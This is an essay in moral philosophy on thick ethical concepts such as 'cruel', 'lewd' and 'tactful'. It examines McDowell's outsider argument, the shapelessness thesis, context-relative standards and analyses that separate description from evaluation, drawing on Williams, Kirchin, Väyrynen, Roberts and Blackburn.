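Imaginative grasp is simulation in this sense. Geertz, quoted in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (Moore, 2003), said that an anthropologist should avoid two extremes, "an ethnography of witchcraft as written by a witch" and one written by a geometer.

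"Cruel" is a bad example for finding out what someone needs in order to apply a concept to new cases, because nearly every reader shares the outlook behind the word and also has the other abilities that might be required. "Lewd" and "chaste" are better examples, since many readers reject the sexual morality that people use them to express.

In an example from Väyrynen that Kirchin discusses, Huey says Madonna's show is lewd. Dewey answers that it is sexually suggestive but not lewd, because it exposes no private parts. Louie thinks there is nothing wrong with explicit sexual display and does not want to use the word at all. He hesitates even to say the show isn't lewd, because people would assume he was taking Dewey's side. Kirchin argues that Louie has to understand what the other two are arguing about to reject it. Following Roberts, Kirchin separates the evaluation that is part of a concept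 from a person's evaluation of that concept. Louie can recognise that calling something lewd condemns it and still think people should stop condemning things in that way.

Louie can also extend the concept to new cases. He can tell that Huey and Dewey would both call a stranger's leering remark on a bus lewd, although the stranger is fully dressed, and that neither would call a nude model in a drawing class lewd. So a person can extend the concept without sharing the outlook at the time.

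A sceptic may reply that Louie grew up among people who used the word in earnest, and is relying on an outlook he once shared. Moore discusses people in this position. Williams thought that modern societies had given up the concept of chastity or drifted away from it, and Moore argues that people who have lost such an outlook can still understand the concept, much as a historian can. They can see that their earlier judgements were correct, and even amounted to knowledge, but they now only mention the concept and no longer use it. In a later paper, "Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts" (2006), Moore distinguished between engaged and disengaged grasp of a concept. A person with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept would correctly apply and can understand those who apply it. A person with an engaged grasp is also prepared to apply it in her own thinking and conduct. This distinction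 separates Louie from Huey, but it does not settle whether Louie gets his answers by simulating the outlook or by knowing about it.

In "Understanding Alien Morals" (2001), Gopal Sreenivasan argued that an anthropologist studying a distant people, whose outlook she may never have shared, can understand their ethical evaluations without accepting them and can continue to regard them as alien. According to Kirchin, he was arguing against a combination of ideas from Susan Hurley and Donald Davidson. On that combined view, an anthropologist who has understood a community's ethical concepts must sincerely accept its evaluations, so the concepts cannot be so alien after all. Kirchin agrees with Sreenivasan, although he thinks Sreenivasan was too hard on the opposing view.

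Kirchin does think that the anthropologist must share a more general interest that the community's concept expresses. If she has the concept of taboo, she knows what it is to regard an act as completely unacceptable, which helps her understand people who apply "taboo" to foods or games that she finds harmless. The same seems true of "lewd". A person can follow the concept without disapproving of sexual display, but she probably needs some experience of embarrassment, or some sense that certain things are private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates McDowell's outsider with someone who cannot engage even imaginatively with the morality behind "lewd". Such a person would be much less able than Louie to follow the concept.

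### How far knowledge and imagination go

The concept of chastity helps to show how simulating an outlook differs from knowing about it. Suppose a student has read that the people she is studying want sex to take place only within marriage. She will correctly expect them to call a faithful wife chaste, which someone who equated chastity with abstinence would get wrong. But she cannot tell from her reading whether they would still call a woman chaste after a soldier had raped her, because she does not know whether they care about what happens to a person's body or about what the person wills. In *The City of God*, which he wrote after the sack of Rome in 410, Augustine argued that women raped in the sack had kept their chastity, because it is a virtue of the mind and another person's act cannot take it away. People who cared mainly about family honour might well have disagreed.

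The student could reach Augustine's answer by imagining what it would be like to care about purity of will. But she could also reach it by learning that this was his concern and reasoning from there, without trying to see its appeal. In this case, knowing about the outlook seems to be enough.

Knowledge is less helpful when several considerations compete. A bawdy toast may be acceptable at a wedding and lewd at a funeral, and a retirement party with grandchildren in the room is somewhere in between. No textbook specifies how much innuendo is too much there. A reader who rejects the concept of lewdness will probably decide by imagining the embarrassment in the room, using her own sense of what suits the occasion and adjusting it for people stricter than she is. This simulation lets her weigh the considerations without a rule from the textbook. A detailed enough textbook might make simulation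 unnecessary, but it would have to cover how to weigh them in situations its author had never thought of.

Simulation can go wrong too, because it relies on the observer's own reactions. Kirchin invents a concept, "schmaboo", that resembles "taboo" except that it applies only to the activities of physically disabled people, does not apply after dark, and carries the death penalty. An anthropologist could imagine being horrified by forbidden acts and never discover the exemption after dark. She would have to notice it or be told about it. Kirchin expects learning the concept to be a long and frustrating process, in which she keeps comparing the community's concepts with her own. He mentions imagination, pretence and role-play as part of this process, but leaves it to philosophers of mind to say how they differ.

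Tracking works well within a narrow range. In Kovesi's example, parents point to an aspirin and teach a small child never to touch small white objects like it, then add an exception for when Daddy gives her one. The child will do as her parents want until she finds a red pill, which the rule doesn't cover. A broadcaster who defines lewdness by a list of body parts is in the same position, and so is Dewey if exposure is his only test. Kirchin imagines an observer who has written down all the descriptive information with a friendly insider's help, and doubts whether the observer could continue with any confidence after the insider left.

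McDowell relied on this intuition, but a tracker with a vastly longer record might still succeed. And if the record includes the insiders' explanations of their verdicts, as the text used to train a language model does, tracking is no longer clearly distinct from knowing about the outlook.

Williams's account of the observer describes well how people usually apply a concept they reject, particularly when they have to weigh competing considerations. It is less convincing about what they must do, because an observer can sometimes get the right answer by reasoning from a statement of what the insiders care about.

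### Classifying by an underlying value

Psychologists have some evidence that people classify by a value even when the visible features suggest a different classification. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman (2013) reported five experiments on "dual character concepts". They proposed that people represent the members of such a category both by concrete features and by the abstract values those features serve to realise. Their best-known example is "scientist". Someone may run experiments and publish results every week but have no interest in finding the truth. Participants tended to accept that there is a sense in which such a person is clearly a scientist, but that ultimately, given what it really means to be one, she is not a scientist at all. They also accepted the reverse for someone who lacks the usual job but is devoted to the values of science. Participants found sentences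 of this form odd with many other nouns, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

Shen-yi Liao, Aaron Meskin and Knobe (2020) later extended the idea to art, and counted "Christian" and "gangster" among such concepts. An atheist can judge that a regular churchgoer is not really a Christian, and someone who doesn't admire gangsters can think that a timid man with a gun and a criminal record isn't really one. If people do make such judgements, they use a value to classify without endorsing it, as Louie does with "lewd".

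The experiments support Williams less directly than this suggests. Participants gave one answer based on the features and another based on the value, so the value did not simply override the features. The wording about what it "really means" to be a scientist may also have encouraged them to think about ideals. Guillermo Del Pinal and Kevin Reuter (2017) explained social roles differently, proposing that people judge whether someone is committed to carrying out the role's function. An observer might be able to list commitment to finding things out as a feature without making any evaluation. Above all, the participants already knew what scientists are for. A more direct test would teach people an invented evaluative word, explain its point to only half of them, and compare how the two groups classify cases unlike the ones they had studied.

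### Whether "seeing the point" explains anything

Someone might object that "she sees the point" just means "she goes on correctly". If the only evidence that the child has grasped the point of "cruel" is that she classifies new cases correctly, then her grasp cannot explain why she does so. The explanation would be as empty as that of Molière's doctor, who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Kovesi is open to this objection because he wrote that the test of whether we understand what "wrong" means is whether we can recognise that an empirically different new act is wrong too.

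Matthieu Queloz's "The Points of Concepts" (2019) helps with part of a reply by addressing a related puzzle. If mastering a concept already requires grasping its point, telling a competent speaker the point should be uninformative, yet such explanations are often informative. Queloz answers that "point" can mean several things. One is the practical point, which is what having the concept does for the people who use it. Another is the concern that animates their use, and this is what a speaker has to grasp to master the concept. A person could therefore master "chaste" and still learn something surprising about what the concept did for the society that used it.

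A practical point can be described without mentioning anyone's ability to classify. We can explain why people who live together need to excuse accidental damage without first asking which acts they call inadvertent, so the explanation is more than a new name for the practice. But this does not fully answer the objection, which was about how an individual goes on to apply the word to new cases. As the monk and the widow show, the practical point may not help someone trying to do that.

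The best reply for the animating concern is that someone who grasps it should be able to do things that the ability to classify cases doesn't guarantee. She should be able to say why the doctor with the needle is not cruel, and what change in his aims would make him cruel. If she has grasped the point of "lewd", she should need fewer examples to learn "prurient" and "immodest", which belong to the same concern, whereas someone who had only tracked verdicts on "lewd" would have to start again with each word. She should also be able to tell when the concept has lost its point. Moore imagines people who use a concept to draw a distinction they believe matches a genetic one, and who abandon the concept when they discover there is no genetic difference. Someone who had only tracked their usage would have no reason to expect them to abandon it.

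If a person could do all this, saying that she had seen the point would be informative, because it would predict more than the classifications that prompted the claim. But the reply does not show that she must have used imagination to see it. If an observer passed every one of these tests after studying only non-evaluative descriptions of past cases, it would be hard to deny that he had grasped the point, and Williams would have been wrong about how a person can come to grasp it.

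## Whether the instances share a resemblance that can be described without evaluation

An outsider's list of the features of cruel acts might keep failing either because the acts have nothing non-evaluative in common or because they have something in common that he has not found. Deciding between these explanations requires some idea of what would count as a resemblance, and the word "similar" gives very little guidance.

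### Similar in what respect

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that someone who calls two things similar has said almost nothing until they specify in what respects. In one of his examples, a spectator at an airport may group the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. They can disagree about which bags are most alike without any of them being mistaken.

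Counting the properties that two things share does not show how similar they are. Suppose that every way of grouping things counts as a property, and that there are only three acts: kicking the dog, forgetting the guest and performing the spinal tap. The kick and the forgetting belong together in two groups, the group of just those two and the group of all three. The same is true of the other pairs. In a world of n things, any two belong together in 2^(n−2) groups, so every pair shares the same number of properties. The kick is more like the forgetting than like the spinal tap only if some groupings matter more than others.

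The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin applied this point to everyday concepts in "The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence" (1985). They noted that plums and lawnmowers share endlessly many features, since both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. Similarity therefore cannot explain why people group things as they do unless something determines which features count and how much. Murphy and Medin thought that people's background theories largely determine this. When a party guest jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, onlookers may conclude that he is drunk, although hardly anyone's idea of drunkenness includes jumping into pools. They classify him as drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, and they would explain it differently if a child were drowning in the pool.

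Murphy and Medin also discussed the clean and unclean animals in Leviticus, which can look like an arbitrary list. The anthropologist Mary Douglas had proposed that the clean animals are those equipped to move in the way typical of animals in the water, on land or in the air. Fish with fins and scales are clean, for example, but eels are not. Other scholars have disputed this proposal, and Douglas later revised it. But if it were right, the list would have a pattern that an outsider could describe in terms of fins, legs and wings. Failing to see a resemblance is weak evidence that none exists, because the observer may have been comparing things in the wrong respects.

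### The chocolate case

Kirchin gives an example in which the right description of an act keeps changing as one learns more facts. A young child desperately wants some chocolate, and an adult refuses to share it with her. This might be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult refuses because the chocolate might rot her teeth. If somebody has hurt the child's feelings and she needs comforting, it might be kinder to share the chocolate despite the risk to her teeth. Giving her more than her fair share might also be kind, even if it is unfair to the other children, if nothing else will stop her crying and the episode is too brief to teach her bad habits.

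Each new fact changes how much the earlier ones matter, but the earlier ones remain true. The child still wants the chocolate when we learn about her teeth, and the chocolate is still bad for her teeth when we learn that she is upset. Kirchin suggests that we could keep adding such facts indefinitely, in which case any non-evaluative list drawn from past kind acts would keep missing new ones.

He also describes a test for such lists. Suppose an observer has recorded the non-evaluative features of every act that insiders have so far called kind. His record looks like this:

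- An act is kind if and only if it has features a, b and c; or b, c and d; or e, f and g; or ...

He then has to use only the list to judge a new act that combines features in a way he hasn't seen before. He can go wrong in two ways. The act may be kind but match nothing on the list. For example, he may have only seen adults refuse children chocolate to protect their teeth, and now sees an adult share chocolate with a crying child. Or the act may match an entry but be cruel because of another feature. An adult might refuse a child chocolate to protect her teeth, then eat it slowly in front of her.

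Almost any word would fail the list test. Someone who has listed the features of every chair he has seen will eventually meet a chair that matches no entry, and he can't use the list alone to classify it. Hare's observer could also go by close resemblance to the listed cases. The list test shows that an observer needs some way of telling which resemblances matter, but not that he has to evaluate anything to find out.

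The chocolate case may also have a non-evaluative pattern. An observer might guess that an act is kind when the agent is trying to spare someone more distress than the act will cause. This description covers both the teeth and the hurt feelings without mentioning either. It is inadequate as it stands, because it leaves out surprise parties and seems to count every routine filling as a kind act by the dentist. Kirchin rejects a similar suggestion, "having concern for others", as too loose to separate kind acts from brave ones. But the failure of a list of facts about teeth and tears does not show that a more abstract description would also fail. Kirchin acknowledges that people who use this argument seldom say what level of description they mean, and tend to assume that the argument works at every level.

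Kirchin also points out that outrunning requires infinitely many ways of being kind. If the number were finite, even 20,005, an observer could in principle list them all and would then never misjudge a new case. Infinitely many kind acts would not be enough, since they could all be kind in the same few ways.

The only reasons he can find to believe that there are infinitely many ways are the chocolate case and others like it, which nobody has continued for more than a few steps. People who feel sure that the variations would never end seem to assume that kindness cannot be captured non-evaluatively, which is what the example was supposed to show. Claiming only that outrunning is likely is not enough, because that claim rests on the same few examples. Scientists have often found a common explanation for things that seemed unrelated, and someone impressed by this might think the opposite is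 likely.

Kirchin therefore makes the more modest claim that evaluative concepts could be impossible to capture in this way, and that nobody will ever be able to tell for certain. An observer whose list has worked so far cannot know that it is complete, so he should be nervous about the next case. Ordinary speakers, however, apply "kind" with confidence, which Kirchin thinks would be strange if they were following a non-evaluative pattern that they could neither state nor recognise in writing.

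He admits that this argument is not conclusive, and it seems even weaker than he suggests. Most people are also confident about which sentences of their native language are grammatical, although linguists are still trying to state the rules and few speakers would recognise them. So people can confidently follow a pattern without knowing what it is.

### What shapelessness means

Blackburn introduced the word "shapeless" for the idea McDowell had described. Roberts explains the shape of a concept as what all the things that fall under it really have in common. Shapelessness is the thesis that no non-evaluative resemblance unifies the things an evaluative concept covers. Kind acts would still have an evaluative shape, because they would all be kind.

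The word "really" is needed because, as Goodman pointed out, any collection of acts has something in common if belonging to that collection counts. Roberts says that anyone who believes in shapelessness must deny that a long string of descriptions joined by "or" amounts to a single property. Kirchin has little sympathy with this restriction and thinks a complete list would represent kindness well enough, even if it were infinitely long.

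This disagreement matters because shapelessness and outrunning can each occur without the other. If there were exactly 20,005 ways of being kind and they had nothing else in common, kindness would be shapeless by Roberts's standard, but an observer could finish the list. There are infinitely many ways for one stick to be longer than another, since sticks can be of any length, but a child can quickly learn to recognise them all. McDowell's claim that the outsider could not predict the insiders' verdicts requires outrunning, which he explains by shapelessness. But a real outsider might be just as unable to predict them if the list were finite but very long.

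Supervenience does not settle whether evaluative concepts are shapeless. Suppose that whether an act is kind depends on ten features, each of which it either has or lacks, so that there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. Now suppose someone tosses a coin for each combination, and counts every act with that combination as kind if the coin lands heads. Acts with the same features always get the same verdict, so supervenience holds. But the kind acts will almost certainly have no interesting resemblance, and knowing the verdicts on a thousand combinations would not help anyone guess the other 24. Real judgements of kindness are not random, but supervenience would hold even if they were. Anyone who thinks there must be a non-evaluative pattern needs another reason, such as the claim that people could not otherwise learn the word from a few examples.

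Roberts thinks that shapelessness restricts which kinds of supervenience one can accept. She thinks it is compatible with the principle that two whole worlds cannot differ in value without differing in some other way, but conflicts with the same principle about individual acts, unless an act's features include those of the entire world around it. The coin example suggests that there is no such conflict, because the verdict on each act depends only on its own ten features and the kind acts are still shapeless.

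### Meaning and extension

Väyrynen distinguishes two readings of the shapelessness thesis. On the weaker reading, the meaning of an evaluative word includes no non-evaluative resemblance, so nobody could find one just by understanding the word. On the stronger reading, no such resemblance unites the things the word correctly applies to, whether or not it is part of the word's meaning.

The weaker reading is easy to accept and conflicts with very few people's views. Blackburn, a noncognitivist, wrote in 1984 that bad people "moralize badly, but need not be confused". Someone with terrible standards of cruelty may understand the word perfectly well, so a noncognitivist need not claim that the right standards are part of its meaning.

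Reductive naturalists can accept the weaker reading too. They hold that evaluative properties are natural properties that one can also describe in non-evaluative terms. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what he would want himself to want if he were fully informed and reasoned without error. Railton's example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Railton offered this as an account of what a person's good is, to be judged partly by how much it explains, and not as an account of what people mean by "good for him". It is therefore compatible with the 'meaning of "good" containing no such description.

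Only the stronger reading conflicts with Railton's proposal. Wiggins replied to Railton in an exchange published in 1993, arguing that evaluative concepts express human interests and that one should not expect to capture them in terms that leave those interests out. According to Kirchin, Wiggins claimed only that there was reason to doubt Railton's naturalism would succeed, not that he had shown it to be impossible.

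This answer would be more persuasive against someone who identified a person's good with a state of his brain. Railton's account refers to what people would want, so it does not leave out human interests. Describing someone's interests also does not require evaluating them, since one can report what a fully informed miser would want without approving of miserliness. Wiggins could reply that "fully informed" contains a hidden judgement about which information matters, but he would have to show this.

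A naturalist can also say that ordinary speakers are wrong about some cases. If Railton's account matches people's judgments in most cases but has surprising implications in a few, the speakers may be the ones who should change their minds. Väyrynen notes that reductionists can say this because the stronger reading is about the correct extension of a word. For the same reason, the outsider's failure to predict the insiders' verdicts is at best indirect evidence for that reading.

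Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger reading in the literature, and he leaves open whether it is true. Even if it is true of thick concepts, this may be only because they contain a shapeless thin concept, as some reductive analyses of "tactful" allow.

### Pain, horses and limbs

Väyrynen asks whether the stronger reading would show anything about evaluation if it were true, rather than trying to refute it. He presents its defenders with a dilemma. If things outside ethics are shapeless in the same way, it is unclear why shapelessness should have special consequences for ethics. If defenders say that only evaluative concepts are shapeless in this way, they need evidence. But the evidence they offer is outrunning, which he thinks has a more general explanation.

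His explanation is that people often cannot say what the things a word applies to have in common without using the word. Little made this point about "cruel", but Väyrynen replies that philosophers have also had notorious difficulty defining "horse" and "red" in independent terms. It also seems hard to specify what is painful without relying on an understanding of "painful", which he does not regard as evaluative.

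He takes another example from morphology, the study of the form and structure of organisms. Knocking out a gene may make no difference to an embryo, because other genes can do the same job, whereas removing a particular group of cells may seriously disrupt its development. The effects can also vary from one situation to another. So the structures that a morphologist classes together may have nothing in common at the level of genes and cells, but nobody concludes from this that morphology is about values.

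The word "horse" is the least convincing of these examples. Although it may be hard to define, someone who had examined fifty horses and fifty donkeys, cows and deer, and had recorded their anatomy without using the word "horse", could probably predict very accurately which of the next hundred animals were horses.

The example from morphology depends on restricting the observer's vocabulary. He might not be able to recognise a limb from a description of its genes alone, but without that restriction he could also record where it is attached, which bones it has and how it moves. McDowell's outsider isn't restricted in this way, so it would be more surprising if he failed.

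Pain is a better example for Väyrynen. A few people are born unable to feel it. Such a person could learn from other people's reactions that burns and broken bones are painful, but she might be unsure about a deep stretch or eating ice cream too quickly. She seems to be in much the same position as McDowell's outsider, because she lacks the experience that makes these cases belong together. McDowell's defenders could say that "painful" is evaluative, since pain is bad for whoever feels it. But then they could no longer assume, as most versions of the argument do, that the outsider can record that the dog and the patient were both in pain.

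Other evaluative words seem to help the outsider a great deal in repairing his list, which seems to favor McDowell's explanation over Väyrynen's. If "cruel" escaped the list only because words in general are hard to define, other evaluative words should not help him much. Suppose someone tells him that cruel acts cause suffering that the victim does not deserve, without a good enough reason. He can now see why the spinal tap is different, provided he understands "deserve" and "good enough". Likewise, the outsider trying to define courage had to exclude acts that were too foolish, and "foolish" is another evaluative word. This suggests that his list lacked evaluation, and not just the one word he was trying to define.

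But the person who cannot feel pain is in a similar position, since she would find "painful" much easier to learn if she understood "ache" and "sting". Evaluative words seem to be one of several families of words that are easy to explain in terms of one another and hard to explain otherwise. If so, evaluation is not unique in this respect, though "cruel" is still harder to learn from outside than "horse".

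### Replies to Väyrynen

Roberts answers this kind of objection with the example of "animal". A sponge, a wasp and a whale may have no distinctive resemblance at the level of their cells or body parts, but they share the non-evaluative property of being animals. The concept therefore has a non-evaluative shape, even if it is shapeless at a lower level. The same reply applies to horses, limbs and pains.

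This is correct, but being an animal counts as a non-evaluative resemblance only because "animal" is a non-evaluative word. Väyrynen points out that if "cruel" were not evaluative in meaning, cruel acts would have a non-evaluative shape too, because they would all be cruel. So we have to decide whether "cruel" is evaluative before asking whether cruelty is shapeless.

Mackie called deliberate cruelty a natural fact, so he might well have said it is not evaluative. Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* gives the example of someone who says we should respond to terrorism with "focused brutality". This person may be badly wrong about what to do, but he does not seem to misunderstand the word "brutal". Roberts can therefore protect the shapelessness thesis from counterexamples such as "horse", but she cannot use it to show Mackie that cruelty is more than a natural fact.

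Dancy and Wiggins offer a different reply. They accept that such lists also fail to capture some other concepts, and they place evaluative concepts in a wider class of interest-relative concepts, whose point comes from a human interest or concern. Väyrynen presumes that "funny" and "tasty" would belong to this class, and perhaps also "knife" and "car". Kovesi's examples of tables and dirt fit this reply well.

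Väyrynen objects that pain and the structures of morphology do not reflect any specifically human interest. The morphological example is weak for the reason already given. Everyone who can feel pain has a strong interest in avoiding it, although other animals share that interest and it is not obviously what makes an experience painful. This reply therefore withstands the objection fairly well, and it is the best of the three. Accepting it means giving up the idea that outrunning is a sign of evaluation, because calling something a knife need not evaluate it. Dancy seems willing to go further. According to Kirchin, Dancy suggested in 2006 that shapelessness may apply to any "resultant" concept, meaning one that applies to a thing because other concepts do.

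McDowell generalises the furthest. He held that even in mathematics, people cannot explain how to go on without relying on some understanding from within the practice, so he could accept that horses and limbs are in the same position as cruelty. Väyrynen calls this position quietism, the view that a practice is subject only to its own standards and needs no independent justification. He thinks it is very controversial when applied so widely, and that most other defenders of shapelessness have no sympathy for it. He also points out that shapelessness does not support quietism, since people who think there are no real values can agree that evaluative words have shapeless extensions.

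In McDowell's defence, his argument against Mackie never required evaluation to be special. If cruel acts have no non-evaluative feature in common, then speakers cannot be detecting one, whatever is true of horses. But McDowell thought they have none because an outsider could not learn the word "cruel", and an outsider can learn "horse". He therefore needs a difference between the two words, and he cannot get it from a point about language that applies equally to both.

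### Standards that vary with the context

The outsider's difficulties may also arise because the extensions of many evaluative words vary with context. Väyrynen compares these words with "old". An old redwood and an old bumblebee may be very different ages, so someone who looked for an age shared by everything people have called old would not find one. But the word is not mysterious, because in a conversation about redwoods the old ones are those above a certain age.

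"Generous" seems to work similarly, since a gift that would be generous from a poor person may be stingy from a millionaire. Väyrynen concludes that there is a set of generous things only relative to a context. He therefore thinks McDowell and Williams are mistaken to ask whether an outsider could master the extension of a thick word. The outsider should first sort his records by context, and may then find a resemblance within each group.

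The proposal works best for words that measure a single quality. On the account of "selfish" that Väyrynen discusses, a selfish act involves preferring one's own happiness to a greater amount of happiness for others. Let n be the happiness the agent gets and m the happiness that others would otherwise have got. The act is selfish in context c if:

- m − n > θ_c

where θ_c is the threshold that applies in that context. Preferring ten units for oneself to twenty for others is more selfish than preferring ten to eleven, and just as selfish as preferring five to fifteen. The meaning of the word does not specify the threshold, which is why someone about to spend £100 on shoes can sensibly wonder whether it is selfish not to give the money to famine relief. But once the context has fixed the threshold, all the selfish acts have a non-evaluative resemblance, because they all exceed it.

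Other words combine several qualities. How painful a day is depends on how intense the pain is and how long it lasts. Suppose someone has eight hours of pain at intensity 2 on Monday and two hours at intensity 7 on Tuesday. If we add the hours to the intensity, Monday scores 10 and Tuesday 9. If we count intensity double, Monday scores 12 and Tuesday 16. Neither the meaning of "painful" nor the facts about the two days determine which weighting to use, and Väyrynen thinks that people may use different weightings in different contexts. Courage is more complicated, since it depends on the size and likelihood of the harm, the value of the goal, and how the agent deals with fear.

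Väyrynen does not claim that this explains every case of outrunning, and it does not seem to explain the chocolate case. He distinguishes between a change in the standard for applying a word and a change in the facts to which people apply it. When we learn that the child's feelings are hurt, we learn a new fact about what would comfort her, so we can change our minds about whether to share the chocolate while keeping the same standard of kindness.

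How the context fixes the standard also matters. For "old", an outsider could learn that the threshold depends roughly on how long things of that kind usually last, and apply this to a species he had never met. "Good philosopher" is harder. Väyrynen observes that departments do hire people, so they must sometimes settle which qualities matter and how much. An outsider could perhaps work out one department's weighting from its past decisions. But the members settled the weighting by judging that originality deserves more weight than carefulness, or the reverse, and another department may judge differently.

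Väyrynen accepts that people often rely on evaluations to fix the standard for a thick word, but denies that the word's meaning requires this. Psychologists, for instance, could stipulate a threshold for selfishness in an experiment without evaluating anyone. This is a good reply to the claim that evaluation must be part of the word's meaning, but it does not help an outsider trying to follow the usage of a community that sets its standards by evaluation. Suppose he has recorded that the insiders call it courageous to enter a burning house for a child and foolish to do so for a wallet. To predict what they will say about someone who goes in for a dog, or for the only copy of a manuscript, he needs to know what they think is worth risking a life for.

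## Accounts that separate description from evaluation

An outsider who wants to predict which risks the insiders will call courageous has to know what they think is worth risking a life for. Many philosophers accept this and still believe that "courageous" combines a non-evaluative description with a separate evaluation. In their view, the outsider's predictions fail because he has only the description.

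Elstein and Hurka (2009) point out in *From thick to thin* that Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, like noncognitivists, expected to analyse words like "courageous" using one or two thin concepts and some description, although they thought that moral judgements express beliefs. Utilitarians and their critics state their theories in terms of good and right, and would be leaving something out if "courageous" evaluated people in a way that no combination of thin concepts and description could express. Kirchin, who rejects separating description from evaluation, grants that doing so gives a simple account of how an anthropologist learns an unfamiliar concept. The anthropologist works out what the word describes, and then whether its users approve or disapprove of what it describes.

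Elstein and Hurka doubt that anyone could learn the interesting thick concepts in this order. They find it compelling that nobody can tell which cases fall under such a concept without making some evaluations, but they claim that someone who analyses the concept into parts can accept this.

### Four analyses of "tactful"

Roberts sets out four reductive analyses of "tactful", which she labels RA1 to RA4. Each explains the concept using only "good" and a non-evaluative description:

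- RA1: An act is tactful if and only if it has a specific non-evaluative property T and is good in virtue of having T.
- RA2: An act is tactful if and only if it has a specific non-evaluative property T and is good in virtue of having T, where no set of principles can capture the contexts in which T makes an act good.
- RA3: An act is tactful if and only if it is good and has some properties of a general non-evaluative sort T that make anything that has them good. The meaning of "tactful" specifies the sort but not the properties.
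- RA4: An act is tactful if and only if it is of a general non-evaluative sort T and is good in virtue of some properties it has through being of that sort, where these properties have no non-evaluative resemblance from one tactful act to the next.

Suppose, for example, that the property T in RA1 is keeping quiet about something that would embarrass the listener. An outsider who has discovered T will correctly expect insiders to call it tactful when a dinner guest does not mention the host's divorce. But he will also expect them to call it tactful when a friend does not mention the spinach in someone's teeth just before a job interview, and they will not.

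Hare held that evaluative judgements are universalizable, so anyone who judges one act good for having T must judge every other act with T good too. T alone then picks out the tactful acts, even though the wording of RA1 seems to allow for the spinach case by requiring T to make the act good. If keeping quiet turns out to be the wrong T, Hare has to find a better one, and the outsider can look for it too. So RA1 implies that the outsider should succeed, and anyone who thinks he would not has a reason to reject RA1.

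A defender of RA2 gives up universalizability. The friend's silence about the spinach has T, but in this context T does not make it good, so it is not tactful. An outsider who knows T can predict that insiders will never call an act tactful if it lacks T, but he cannot tell which of the acts that have T they will call tactful. Roberts explains why the influence of context must not follow principles that someone could write down. If silence were tactful except before interviews and weddings, the outsider could add those exceptions to T. The longer description would then pick out the tactful acts by itself, and RA2 would become RA1.

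RA3 is the account from Elstein and Hurka that resembles the bank's loan formula. It keeps universalizability, because it counts any act with the right properties as tactful. A real outsider will therefore probably fail to extend the concept to new cases, but one with unlimited time could succeed.

On RA4, unlimited time would not help the outsider apply "tactful" to new cases. He might learn that tact has something to do with other people's feelings, and so would not expect anyone to call a bridge tactful. Beyond that, the past cases share no non-evaluative feature that he could look for in new ones. McDowell predicted this failure, but RA4 still divides "tactful" into "good" and a description.

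Roberts concludes that the outsider argument defeats only RA1. She says this before she introduces RA4, but the same reasoning applies to it, because on RA4 nobody could pick out the tactful acts without judging which ones are good. The outsider's failure is therefore poor evidence that a thick concept has no parts, since on RA2, RA3 and RA4 he fails because he is missing one of the parts.

### Blackburn on what we find funny

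Blackburn replied to McDowell's 1981 paper in the same collection. He did not try to find a non-evaluative resemblance among the things an evaluative word covers, and wrote that "there is no a priori reason to expect there to be a unifying feature" (quoted in Blomberg).

The clearest example is "funny", which Blackburn used in his book *Ruling Passions* (1998). A pun can be funny, and so can a pompous man losing his hat, or a pause that goes on slightly too long. They seem to have nothing in common except that they amuse people. It is easier to believe that many different things set off the same reaction in us than that they share a comic property that would exist even if nobody had a sense of humour, and hardly anyone concludes the latter. If "cruel" also expresses a reaction, noncognitivists should not be surprised that cruel acts are shapeless. Shapelessness is then no evidence for moral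 realism, because the noncognitivist can explain it at least as well.

McDowell also worried that people who respond to a different feature each time may only be "sounding off" rather than making judgements. Blackburn answered that going on in the same way requires that "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently", and not that everything we react to in a certain way be of one kind. Suppose a woman condemns her landlord as cruel for evicting a family in winter and excuses her brother for doing the same. She should either point to a difference between the two evictions or change her mind about one of them.

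Blomberg connects this requirement with supervenience. On its own, the requirement is easy to meet, because the woman can always find a difference, such as the colour of her brother's front door. It constrains her only if the difference must be relevant, and whether the colour of a door is relevant to cruelty is itself an evaluative question. Blackburn could say that judgements of relevance express further attitudes, which other people can criticise. This seems enough to distinguish calling an act cruel from groaning at it. But it does not give the outsider a rule to learn, since he would need to know which differences the insiders care about.

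A realist might also question the comparison with humour. People laugh at things they later decide were not funny, so "funny" does not simply apply to whatever makes them laugh. In 1985 McDowell made a similar point about danger, which merits fear and does not merely cause it. A noncognitivist can reply that to judge that something merits laughter is to endorse laughing at it. What a community would endorse laughing at may be as varied as what makes it laugh, so Blackburn's explanation of shapelessness still holds.

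According to Blomberg, the only words Blackburn explicitly calls shapeless are "funny", "gross" and "divine", and he thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape. One of his reasons is that people use such words to influence one another. Someone who urges her son to be courageous must have some idea of what she is recommending, such as overcoming dangers that would daunt other people. This is a good reason for thinking that "courageous" has some general descriptive content, but not for thinking that this content fixes the word's extension. Walking along the parapet of a bridge for a bet would daunt most people, but it is merely stupid rather than courageous.

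### "Fat" said with a sneer

In 1992 Blackburn gave an example of an attitude that affects how people apply a word without being part of its meaning. Some people despise fat people and express this by saying "fat" with a sneer. The word keeps its usual meaning, and the tone of voice expresses the contempt. The opera singer Luciano Pavarotti was unquestionably fat, but Blackburn thought that many of these people would not want to call him fat in that tone, because he was "so transcendentally uncontemptible in other ways".

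An outsider could identify all the fat people by weighing them, but he would not know which of them the sneerers exempt. Roberts counts the example as roughly a case of RA2, with fatness as the property T. She adds that there must be no complete list of the reasons for exempting someone. If the sneerers exempted only great tenors, the outsider could learn to do the same.

The attitude may not change the word's extension, although Blackburn puts it this way. If "fat" still means fat, it correctly applies to Pavarotti in any tone of voice, and the sneerers are only choosing not to apply it to him. Their attitude changes whom they are willing to describe with a sneer. This is still a problem for McDowell, since he asked whether an outsider could predict what insiders will say. If what people say depends partly on whom they despise, the outsider can fail to predict it even when the word has a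 purely non-evaluative meaning.

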